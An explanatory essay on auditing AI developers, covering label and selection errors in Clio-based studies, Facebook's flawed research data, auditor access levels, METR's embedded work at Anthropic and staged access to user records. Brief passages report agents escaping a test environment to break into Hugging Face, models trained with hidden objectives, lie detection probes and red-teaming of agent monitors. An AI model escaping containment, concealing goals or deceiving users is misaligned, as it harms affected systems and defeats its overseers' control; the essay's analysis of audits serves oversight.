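Even when the software applies a definition correctly, readers may understand the term differently. The Stanford team's definition of "consequential" includes an email to a client that needs careful wording. In one of the WildChat examples that Shao and colleagues publish, a user wants a 1,000-word school presentation on the Rohingya crisis in Myanmar. The presentation counts as consequential because it has an audience, concerns a sensitive political issue and can affect the student's marks. That classification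 is defensible, but I suspect most people who read that 56% of tasks were consequential wouldn't expect the figure to include homework.

### Labels that exaggerate

If a question requires an answer, Claude will give one even when the conversation contains no evidence. In an example invented by Anthropic, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running. It might record someone who asks for book recommendations as disliking running, on the grounds that readers prefer to sit still.

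If a team asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them, and the report will make ordinary conversations look like failures. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to select conversations that might have a problem.

The Stanford team used a filter of this kind for "friction", and 49.7% of conversations passed it. That figure is not a failure rate, because the filter accepted any misunderstanding or difficulty, including a request that Claude had to ask about. The paper also says that friction often helped people get a better result.

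Cluster descriptions also tend to overstate problems. Clio's instructions include a slight preference for clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. As a result, the descriptions may present legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence", and Claude's agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy".

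This bias is useful in a monitor that looks for leads, because a person will check them before acting, but it makes the monitor a bad way to measure a harm. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 conversations is titled "Uncritical sycophancy", but Claude flattered only 50 of the users and simply agreed with the other 950. Using the cluster's size as a count of the harm would overstate it by a factor of 20.

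The 2024 tests found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster, but they covered only topics, not judgements of how Claude behaved or how users felt. This matters most for the Oxford study, which depends on both kinds of judgement. If Claude rates both sides of a friendly conversation as warm, the two ratings will rise and fall together even if Claude's warmth had no effect on the user.

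Anthropic advises researchers not to use clusters for strong claims about how common a harm is. It recommends fixed categories for that purpose, with clusters to show what each category contains. The Stanford figure of 56% comes from fixed categories, but Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check the labels on Claude data. They expect that a small number are wrong, which is a reasonable guess, but they couldn't measure the error rate.

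### What Anthropic controlled

The samples, which Anthropic drew, left out its business customers, so employees who use Claude through a company account don't appear in them. This is a serious gap in studies of how people work with AI. METR's sample was even narrower because it included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Those users may write different software from people who refused.

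Anthropic also redacted or removed some of the clusters before sharing the results.

| Team | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford (not counting the removed question) | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Removals this small can't overturn a finding about common behaviour. Even if 4.28% of conversations had been missing from the Stanford team's tally of stakes, a measured share of 56% would mean a true share between 54% and 58%. But the missing conversations could include every case of a rare harm.

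Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies, but Anthropic says it shared most such violations and removed only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. The difference hardly affects a study of collaboration at work, but it would be crucial for a study of misuse, because under the first account the misuse would be missing from the data.

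The contracts left the researchers free to publish unwelcome results. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, its own confidential information, research accuracy, and anything that might help people break its rules. It requested some corrections to how the teams described its method. It has also released the exact data each team received, so anyone can repeat the analysis of the totals.

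Freedom to publish doesn't protect against a skewed sample, because the researchers would publish the wrong answer in good faith. There is no sign that Anthropic skewed the sample, though it did choose partners it already knew and trusted. That makes sense for a pilot, but an audit for the public would need a way to check the sample that doesn't depend on the company's good intentions.

### Errors that more data can't fix

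Random error is the chance difference between a sample and the whole population, and it shrinks as the sample grows. For the Stanford figure of 56%, it is about a quarter of a percentage point either way at the 95% confidence level. With ten times as many conversations, it would fall to less than a tenth of a point.

Selection error arises when some kinds of record are more likely than others to enter the data. A larger sample drawn in the same way has the same error. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* gives an example from India in 2021. One survey of COVID-19 vaccination typically had 25,000 respondents and another had 2,700. Compared with official records, the larger survey had an average error of 37% and the smaller one 14%. The larger survey's size also made its wrong answer look precise.

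Labelling error arises when the software puts a record in the wrong category. If p is the true share of consequential tasks, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate, the measured share m is:

m = tp + f(1 − p), so p = (m − f) / (t − f)

If Claude labelled 95% of consequential tasks as consequential but also gave that label to 30% of other tasks, a measured share of 56% would mean a true share of 40%. The 95% and 30% rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Reading another million conversations would make the 56% estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

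Researchers who use language models to label text often overlook how wrong labels can affect their statistical conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking (2025)* reviewed papers on this kind of labeling and found only four that raised the concern. About three-quarters of the studies used only English text, so their accuracy figures may not apply to users who write in other languages.

Comparisons can be reliable despite some labelling errors. METR found that Claude's time estimates correlated with how long developers had taken in an earlier study. Doubling every estimate would double the estimated time savings without changing the correlation, so the correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. But if Claude overestimates equally for old and new models, the error cancels out when METR compares them.

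It wouldn't cancel out if programmers gave newer models different kinds of tasks. METR also had reason to be careful with the absolute figures. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applied a similar method to 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff and estimated that they finished tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI. The author believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

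### Half of Facebook's US users

Facebook's data for Social Science One, a programme that gives academics access to company data, shows how long a selection error can go unnoticed. The data covered more than 38 million web links shared on Facebook, with figures for how many users had viewed, clicked and shared each one. To protect privacy, Facebook added random noise to the figures and left out links with fewer than about 100 public shares.

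*Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) compared Facebook's data set with a panel run by Nielsen, an audience-measurement company. The panel recorded every link its members visited, including obscure ones. In a random sample of 1,000 links that members clicked on Facebook in December 2018, 2.5% of clicks went to fake news sites. The figure in Facebook's data set was 10%.

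Most of the difference came from the minimum of 100 shares. People often share fake news publicly but rarely share shopping pages or private photo albums that way. The researchers looked up each link from the Nielsen sample in Facebook's data and recalculated the proportions using only the links they found there.

| Type of link | Share of clicks in the Nielsen sample | Share of these links that were in Facebook's data | Share of clicks among those links |
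|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 84% | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 50% | 39% |
| Everything else | 74% | 23% | 55% |

A minimum group size can therefore distort a total as well as hide small groups. The noise causes less trouble because researchers know how much there is and can correct for it, which they can't do for links they have never seen. Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* warns that ignoring the noise can exaggerate a relationship or even reverse it.

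The minimum explained a rise from 2.5% to 7%, but not the further rise to 10%. In September 2021, about six weeks after the paper appeared, Facebook announced that it had accidentally left out US users with no detectable political leanings, about half of all its US users. In an *Addendum* to their paper, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with the corrected data. The figure for fake news fell from 10% to 7%, exactly what was expected from the minimum alone.

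The effect of the missing users was visible in July, but it was easy to attribute to other causes. For example, the Nielsen panel covered only desktop computers, whereas Facebook's data included phones. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, finally exposed the error by comparing the data with figures that Facebook had published about its most popular posts (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*).

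By then, researchers had used the flawed data for about 19 months. Gary King, who co-chaired Social Science One, said in a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* that dozens of papers relied on it. One researcher apparently worried that Facebook was undermining the research on purpose. The corrected figures make that unlikely, at least for fake news, because the error had made Facebook look worse than it was.

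The 100-share minimum also distorted trends. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* tracked 46 countries from 2017 to 2021 and found that most followed nearly the same path despite their different politics. This was probably because Facebook changed how it ranked posts, which changed how many links reached 100 shares. An apparent jump in sharing at the start of the pandemic was mostly the end of a trend that had begun in mid-2019.

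Anthropic could run into a similar problem because it plans to raise its minimum group size substantially. Some small categories will then disappear from its reports even if users' behavior doesn't change. Anyone who compares studies from different years will need to know the minimum group size used in each.

A data set with known faults can still be useful. Giglietto kept using Facebook's, and in *Beyond the share button*, Giglietto and Marino (2026) studied 130,448 of its most widely circulated links. The data set's minimum for including a link matters less in a study of popular links, which easily pass it.

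### Ways to check a finding

The most direct test of the labels is to plant records with known answers. An auditor could write 200 conversations that contain a particular harm and have the company mix them into the sample after drawing it. If the software labels 180 of them correctly, its true positive rate is about 90%, probably between 85% and 93%. Anthropic obtained its 94% accuracy figure for topics this way, except that its own staff supplied the test conversations.

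An auditor also needs harmless test conversations, and far more of them. To show that the software wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000, the auditor would have to plant about 30,000 with no false flags. Language models can write that many cheaply, but the software may do better on their tidy conversations than on real ones.

The auditor could instead plant conversations through ordinary accounts, without telling the company. That would also test whether the sample is fair, but very few of the planted conversations would end up in it, and attackers used the same method against the copy of Clio. Inserting the conversations openly after the sample is drawn seems better, even though it doesn't test whether the sample is fair.

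Repeated runs show how much the results vary when nothing about the users has changed. At Clio's 2024 prices, another run on 250,000 conversations would cost about $120, though the staff time to review the new clusters for privacy would cost much more. If a finding disappears in the second run, researchers should drop it.

A finding that reappears in a repeated run could still be wrong, because the same model may repeat the same mistakes. For example, in the Stanford data, one question put about 7.9% of all conversations in the "high stakes" category, and a separate yes-or-no question found 7.8%. The close match shows that Claude's answers are stable, but both questions used nearly the same definition, so a flaw in it would affect both. A repeated run is a much better test if the wording or the model is changed.

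A second data source can reveal selection errors that rerunning the analysis cannot. Even a small source can be enough, as Nielsen's 1,000 links were. When two sources disagree, researchers have to work out which is wrong. Allen and colleagues set a good example by applying Facebook's restriction to the smaller data set and checking whether the result matched Facebook's numbers.

Agreement between sources can also mislead. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) compared a Facebook report on popular websites with data from its own panel of users. The Markup got a similar top 20 when it counted how many people had seen each site, as Facebook had. But many sensationalist sites ranked above mainstream news when it counted how often sites appeared in people's feeds. Facebook's numbers held up, but its choice of measure had left out important information about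 what people saw most often.

A second source is harder to find for chatbots because no outside company records what people type the way Nielsen records the pages they visit. Volunteers could donate their conversations, but that sample would leave out people with something to hide.

The strongest check on labels is to let an outsider read a small random sample of the raw records under supervision. Suppose a reader opens 200 conversations that Claude labelled consequential or high stakes and 200 with a task that it placed lower. The reader agrees with 170 of the first group (85%) and would move 20 of the second group up (10%). The corrected share is then:

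0.56 × 85% + 0.44 × 10% = 52%

The margin of error is about three points, which is good enough for most purposes. Achieving it requires a stranger to read 400 people's conversations, or about one in 600 of those in the study. That loss of privacy seems justified for a finding that may influence laws or company policy, as long as the reader can't copy anything or see who wrote it. The auditor should also choose the 400 using its own random numbers, so that the company can't select the ones where its software did well.

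Reading a small sample works much less well for rare harms. If the software flags five conversations in 250,000, a reader can open all five and check whether the flags were right. But if it also misses five, a reader who opens 400 unflagged conversations has less than a 1% chance of finding any of them. Planted records are a better way to estimate how many such cases the software misses.

Even the full text of a conversation may not show how someone felt, since a polite user can leave disappointed. *Beyond Fluent Responses (2026)* asked users whether each reply had dissatisfied them, then tested whether this could be detected from what they typed next. The Oxford team's findings about emotion would need a similar test, with users who agree to answer questions about their own conversations.

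## How much access do outside auditors need?

An outsider can check how the software labelled 400 conversations by reading them, but auditors also have to judge the model and the company behind it. The access they need depends on the question. They can measure whether a model treats two groups differently by sending it enough queries. To detect a company that passes off false answers as the model's own, they usually need to see inside the model. To learn what the company knew about a problem, they need access to its documents and staff.

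### Black-box, white-box and documentary access

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot helps people like Joan Pell to forge doctors' letters.

An auditor with black-box access can only send a chatbot requests and read its replies, as a customer does. For example, they could send 500 requests for forged letters and count how many the chatbot fulfils.

With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The auditor might learn from those numbers that the model recognised a request as forgery and helped anyway. Grey-box access lies in between and might include the probability the model gave each word of its reply, but not the numbers from its layers.

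An auditor with documentary access can read internal documents and logs and question staff. Only this kind of access could show that employees had known about the forged letters for months. When METR (2025) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, the company provided existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

A company can give auditors one kind of access without the others. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could answer only seven questions agreed in advance. METR, which took part, read thousands of log entries on company laptops, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*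 (2026). But the investigators couldn't send any queries to the main model involved, so they could study what it had done but couldn't test whether it would do it again.

Auditors with full access to a model can still miss part of the system. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that an agent also depends on the software around the model, and that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

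### Is black-box access enough?

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than send a model queries and read its replies. Later tests mostly support this view, though the advantage of deeper access varies a lot.

Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its training data found the objective, and the team with only black-box access didn't. This clearly supports deeper access, but it doesn't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the training data. In a 2026 comparison of lie detectors, those that used a model's internals only slightly outperformed those that didn't.

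### The November 2026 study

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether auditors could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. The auditor in each test was a probe, a small neural network they trained to do the audit. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it could make and the probe's size, and ran every combination 64 times with different random settings.

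| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe had to work out | How far apart a model's average predictions are for two groups | Whether the developer reported the model's answer to a different query | Whether a language model's reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
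| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 to 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Size of the probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | More queries and a larger probe | Deeper access | Access to one hidden layer |

With all but the smallest probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error in the estimated fairness gap by 4 to 10 percentage points. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

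A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see. Even an auditor who only counts approvals can measure the gap precisely with enough queries. When approval rates are near 50%, 50 queries per group give a margin of error of about 0.20 at the 95% confidence level, and 5,000 per group reduce it to 0.02. A company that gives a fairness auditor access to the model's internals but allows only 100 queries has therefore provided the wrong kind of access.

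**Swapped answers.** A lender whose model would reject an applicant could hide this from an auditor by reporting the model's answer for a similar applicant whom it would accept. Goyal and colleagues simulated this trick and made it hard to spot by choosing a similar case that the model judged with about the same confidence.

Each probe's score is how often it would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only a yes or no scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or how many queries they got, because a "yes" looks the same whoever it is about. Adding the model's raw score raised the result by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing.

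Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, though that average includes the smallest probes and the probes with the fewest queries. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the yes-or-no answer.

An auditor of a public chatbot could also send the same queries through an ordinary customer's account and compare the replies, though the study didn't test this. The method wouldn't work for a lender's private model. With a chatbot, the auditor would have to repeat each query many times because the replies vary from one attempt to the next.

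In the third test, a language model received a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

| Average score | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for not having the last hidden layer, but the best results needed both the layer and the extra transcripts. A probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so a company that doesn't want to reveal its whole model could offer only the last hidden layer and still give the auditor most of the benefit, at least for this task.

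With only the text of the replies, the probes scored higher on Google's Gemma (0.91) than on Mistral (0.78), so an access rule based on tests of Gemma would have given an auditor of Mistral too little access.

These scores fell sharply on kinds of lies that were absent from the probes' training data. With the most transcripts and full access, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Using more transcripts often slightly lowered the scores on new kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect traces that the instruction to deceive leaves in the model's internals, rather than the lie itself.

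That is a serious limitation for auditors, who can't know in advance how a model will lie. White-box access seems much less useful without examples of the kind of lie the model tells to train on.

The study also used very small classifiers with only five inputs for the first two tasks, and auditors with a better method might learn more from the same access. The study didn't vary access to weights, training data or documents. Its results are useful for deciding how much access auditors need to a model, but not to the company as a whole.

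### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that auditors examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside the company even if it is never released. The access they propose includes model internals, training processes, the use of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. They say the amount of access should depend on the scope of the audit and how certain its conclusions need to be, which they grade in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

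| Level | What the auditor relies on and examines | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Leans more on information from the company, and mainly judges particular systems | A starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Take fewer assumptions for granted. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out material deception | Research and early trials |

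Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice at the time, and say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. So auditors could not yet reliably expose a company determined to deceive.

They also warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They therefore want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An auditor who visits once a year needs some continuing access to know when that happens.

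### METR's desks at Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops and office space, and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

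METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in categories defined in advance, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides what falls into them. Examples include customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

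Some outside auditors have already had deep access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and later took part in a similar test at OpenAI. They found new weaknesses at both companies, according to METR's *Updates*. An auditor with an ordinary customer account couldn't have run those tests.

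The first big report from the new arrangement shows the value of access and how little of what auditors learn may reach the public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

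Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and it added that the overall speedup might plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public wording and METR's figure are both accurate, but most readers would draw different conclusions from them.

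METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even unlimited querying of the models would not have revealed how the two versions of the report differed.

The public can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's main estimate. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers how much evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement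 of that evidence.

### Is METR independent enough?

Some critics don't think METR deserves that trust. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

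METR has stronger financial protections. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the assessments, though it gave METR free use of its models for the work. IT之家 reports that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and relies on funding from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. METR's policy is to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. It secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably afford more staff.

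METR's reports also give some evidence of its independence, since METR disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold and disclosed how much was redacted. But I think SE Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. An organisation whose work depends on that access has a reason to avoid a serious falling-out.

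Companies can also refuse an outside test. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

### Secrets, privacy and theft

Companies' most common objection to deeper access is that it could reveal trade secrets, such as how they train their models or how much computing power they use. The worry is reasonable, but refusing white-box access doesn't remove the risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with ordinary black-box access worked out characteristics of a model, extracted some of its training data or used its replies to train a competing one. A company can also give white-box access without handing over a copy of the model, by running the auditor's queries on its own computers and returning the values from one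 hidden layer. In the lie test, the values from one layer were enough for most of the benefit.

User privacy is a weaker reason to refuse access, because many audits don't need users' conversations. The study's probes worked with made-up cases and benchmark transcripts. When auditors need to know how people use a product, they can often start with totals, as the researchers in Anthropic's 2026 pilot did. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The auditor would then need some way to check the summaries, as Clio's users do.

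The risk of theft is harder to dismiss, because every auditor with deep access is another target for hackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Least privilege therefore applies within the auditing organisation too. Company laptops should also help, since the auditor has less need to keep copies elsewhere.

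Other industries manage similar risks. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers, product testing laboratories and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. For higher-risk medical devices, the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires private inspection bodies to examine manufacturers' technical files and visit their factories unannounced.

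These examples show that outsiders can handle confidential material under clear rules. They are a less convincing argument for giving auditors a copy of a model's weights, because a thief could use stolen weights to run the model but couldn't use a company's stolen accounts to run the company. There is a good case for letting auditors read almost anything while they are on the company's premises, but keeping the weights on the company's own machines.

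### What the rules say about access

A law can require an audit without specifying what the auditor may see. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An annual audit could mean a week of interviews or six people working on company laptops, so what auditors can find depends greatly on the access they are given.

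In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", in Anthropic's words. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A company could partner with an auditor while giving it little more than a customer's account.

The EU's Digital Services Act is much more specific about access, but these rules cover online platforms and search engines, so they apply to a chatbot only if it counts as one. Article 40 applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It lets regulators demand the data they need to check compliance and lets approved researchers obtain data to study systemic risks. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data.

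Those researchers apply to a national regulator instead of the company. Once the regulator requests the data, the company has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way of providing the data. The company can raise the same objections that AI companies raise with auditors, but the regulator decides whether to accept them.

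Auditors have their own right of access under Article 37, which requires these large services to pay for an independent audit every year. The company must give the auditors all relevant data, let them onto its premises and answer their questions. METR has comparable access at Anthropic only because the company agreed to it. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

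## Can access be widened only when a warning calls for it?

Yes, but only if the company still has the records and its first check can detect the harm. Under staged access, staff work with totals by default and open individual records only after a stated warning. In a hypothetical example with a million accounts, one extra step reduces the number of innocent people identified from about 1,000 to about 10. Later steps can't recover a harmful account that the first one missed. Emergency exceptions can also become routine, as they have with hospital records.

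### Four stages

Here is an invented policy for forged medical letters like Joan Pell's.

| What staff can see | Trigger | Who approves | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly totals | None | Nobody | None |
| A sample of pseudonymised records | Letters requesting sleeping tablets double in a week, or a pharmacy complains | The head of the safety team | 7 days |
| One account's raw records | The coded history shows letters from three or more surgeries | A privacy officer outside the safety team | 48 hours |
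| The user's name | A reviewer concludes that the letters are forged and that the police need to know | The privacy officer and a lawyer | Until the case closes |

A trigger has to be specific enough for somebody else to check. "Three or more surgeries" is specific enough, but "suspicious activity" could justify opening almost anything. Software logs who opens each record, when they open it and which trigger they relied on. The readers can't edit this log, and someone outside the safety team reviews it. If the sample turns out to consist of receptionists, the readers don't open any more records.

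Staff often don't need the name at all. Software can suspend "user 7f3a" without telling anyone that the user is Pell.

Some companies already widen access in steps. Anthropic's safety staff can trace a suspicious Clio cluster to the accounts behind it. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation for the Azure OpenAI service, authorised employees can read flagged prompts and responses on secure workstations after a team manager approves the request. This approval is a real check, but a weak one if the manager is also responsible for the investigation. Customers whom Microsoft has approved for "modified abuse monitoring" are exempt from this human review.

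### A million accounts

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 accounts are causing serious harm. An automated test screens every account and flags 90% of the harmful accounts and 0.1% of the harmless ones, which comes to 90 harmful accounts and about 1,000 harmless ones. If staff looked up the name behind every flag, they would identify about 1,000 innocent people.

Now suppose the company first runs a history test on the flagged accounts' pseudonymised records. The test has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If its errors are independent of the screening test's, 81 harmful accounts and about 10 harmless ones remain flagged.

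| | Harmful accounts identified | Harmful accounts missed | Innocent people identified | Share of identified accounts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test alone | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Both tests, independent mistakes | 81 | 19 | 10 | 89% |
| Both tests, half of the false flags repeated | 81 | 19 | 500 | 14% |
| Both tests, identical mistakes | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |

With the history test, the company identifies about 990 fewer innocent people but misses nine more harmful accounts. That seems worthwhile for spam. It might not be for planned killings, and the company could have a person review the accounts that the test clears.

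The innocent people still lose some privacy, because software or a reviewer goes through their coded records. But the extra step makes careful approval more realistic. At five minutes per request, an approver would need about 91 hours to consider 1,090 names, but less than 8 hours for 91 names.

### When both tests make the same mistakes

Assuming that the two tests make mistakes independently is convenient but probably unrealistic. The harmless accounts that a screening test flags tend to be unusual, such as those of crime novelists and security consultants, and a second test may flag them for the same reasons.

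Language models seem to share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a classifier called Jev with three language models that graded the same texts. On the mistakes Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer. Independent mistakes would have matched about half the time. If a history test repeated 96% of the screening test's false flags, staff would identify 960 innocent people instead of 10. The models graded material such as essays and chatbot replies, so the rate for abuse detection could be quite different.

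*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared mistakes are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. An AI company would naturally want to use its own best model for both tests, but that may be the worst choice because both tests could then make the same mistakes.

Using different evidence should help more than asking another model the same question. If both tests check whether a letter looks forged, both may flag receptionists. A history test that counts surgeries would clear a receptionist who writes for one and leave Pell, who wrote for four, flagged. The company should also measure the history test's false positive rate on harmless accounts that the screening test has flagged. The rate on ordinary accounts could be much lower, so using it would make the combination look better than it is.

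### Searching outward from a known case

When staff confirm that one account is harmful, they also have a reason to look at others. If the account belongs to a fraud ring, they will want to check the accounts connected to it, for example through a shared payment card. Acting on those connections can reveal something about innocent people.

In an example from Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private*, you have a rare, stigmatised disease and have talked about it with your uncle, who is a specialist, and with your small-town doctor. The police arrest both men for fraud involving the disease. Your neighbours wonder what connects the two men, and guess that you are the connection and that you have the disease.

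Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, designed a search that limits this kind of inference. They divide people into targets, whom an authority wants to find, and protected people, who get a formal privacy guarantee. The authority doesn't know at first who is in which group. It can learn a person's group by investigating them, for instance with a background check or a medical test, but it can carry out only a limited number of investigations.

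The search works like this:

1. Start with a known target and investigate that person's contacts.
2. Whenever a contact turns out to be a target, investigate their contacts too, and continue until there is nobody left to check in this group.
3. To find a separate group, score everyone else by their closeness to the known targets, such as the number of contacts they share.
4. Add random noise to the scores, then investigate people in order from the highest score until another target turns up. Return to step 1 with that person.

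Steps 1 and 2 need no noise because the set of targets they find depends only on the links between targets, not on a protected person's contacts. In step 3, those contacts can affect which targets are found. The patient knows both the uncle and the doctor, which raises the doctor's score once the authority has found the uncle. The noise makes it hard to tell whether the link through the patient led to the doctor.

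The guarantee is a form of differential privacy. If one protected person's contacts were completely different, the probability of any list of discovered targets would change by a factor of at most e^((k − 1)ε), where k is the number of separate groups found. The privacy loss therefore grows with the number of groups, not the number of people investigated. Kearns and colleagues used ε = 0.05, so the maximum factor would be just under 2 if the search found 13 groups after the original one.

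They tested the method on a network of 235,710 film actors, linked by shared film appearances, and used a simulation to choose the targets. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search found almost as many as an ordinary one, and the factor levelled off at about 1.17. When the targets were scattered in small groups, both searches investigated mostly innocent people and found few targets.

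An AI company could therefore use the method against a large spam network, but the method would be little help in finding lone forgers like Pell. The noise in the tests typically changed a score by about 20 shared contacts. If two groups were connected only by a single payment card, noise of that size would hide the connection.

The guarantee protects people's contacts but not their status, and it doesn't limit how many innocent people the authority investigates. Kearns and colleagues point out that an authority investigating everyone would satisfy the guarantee perfectly, since it wouldn't be using anyone's contacts. The number of investigations needs a separate limit, which in their model comes from the budget.

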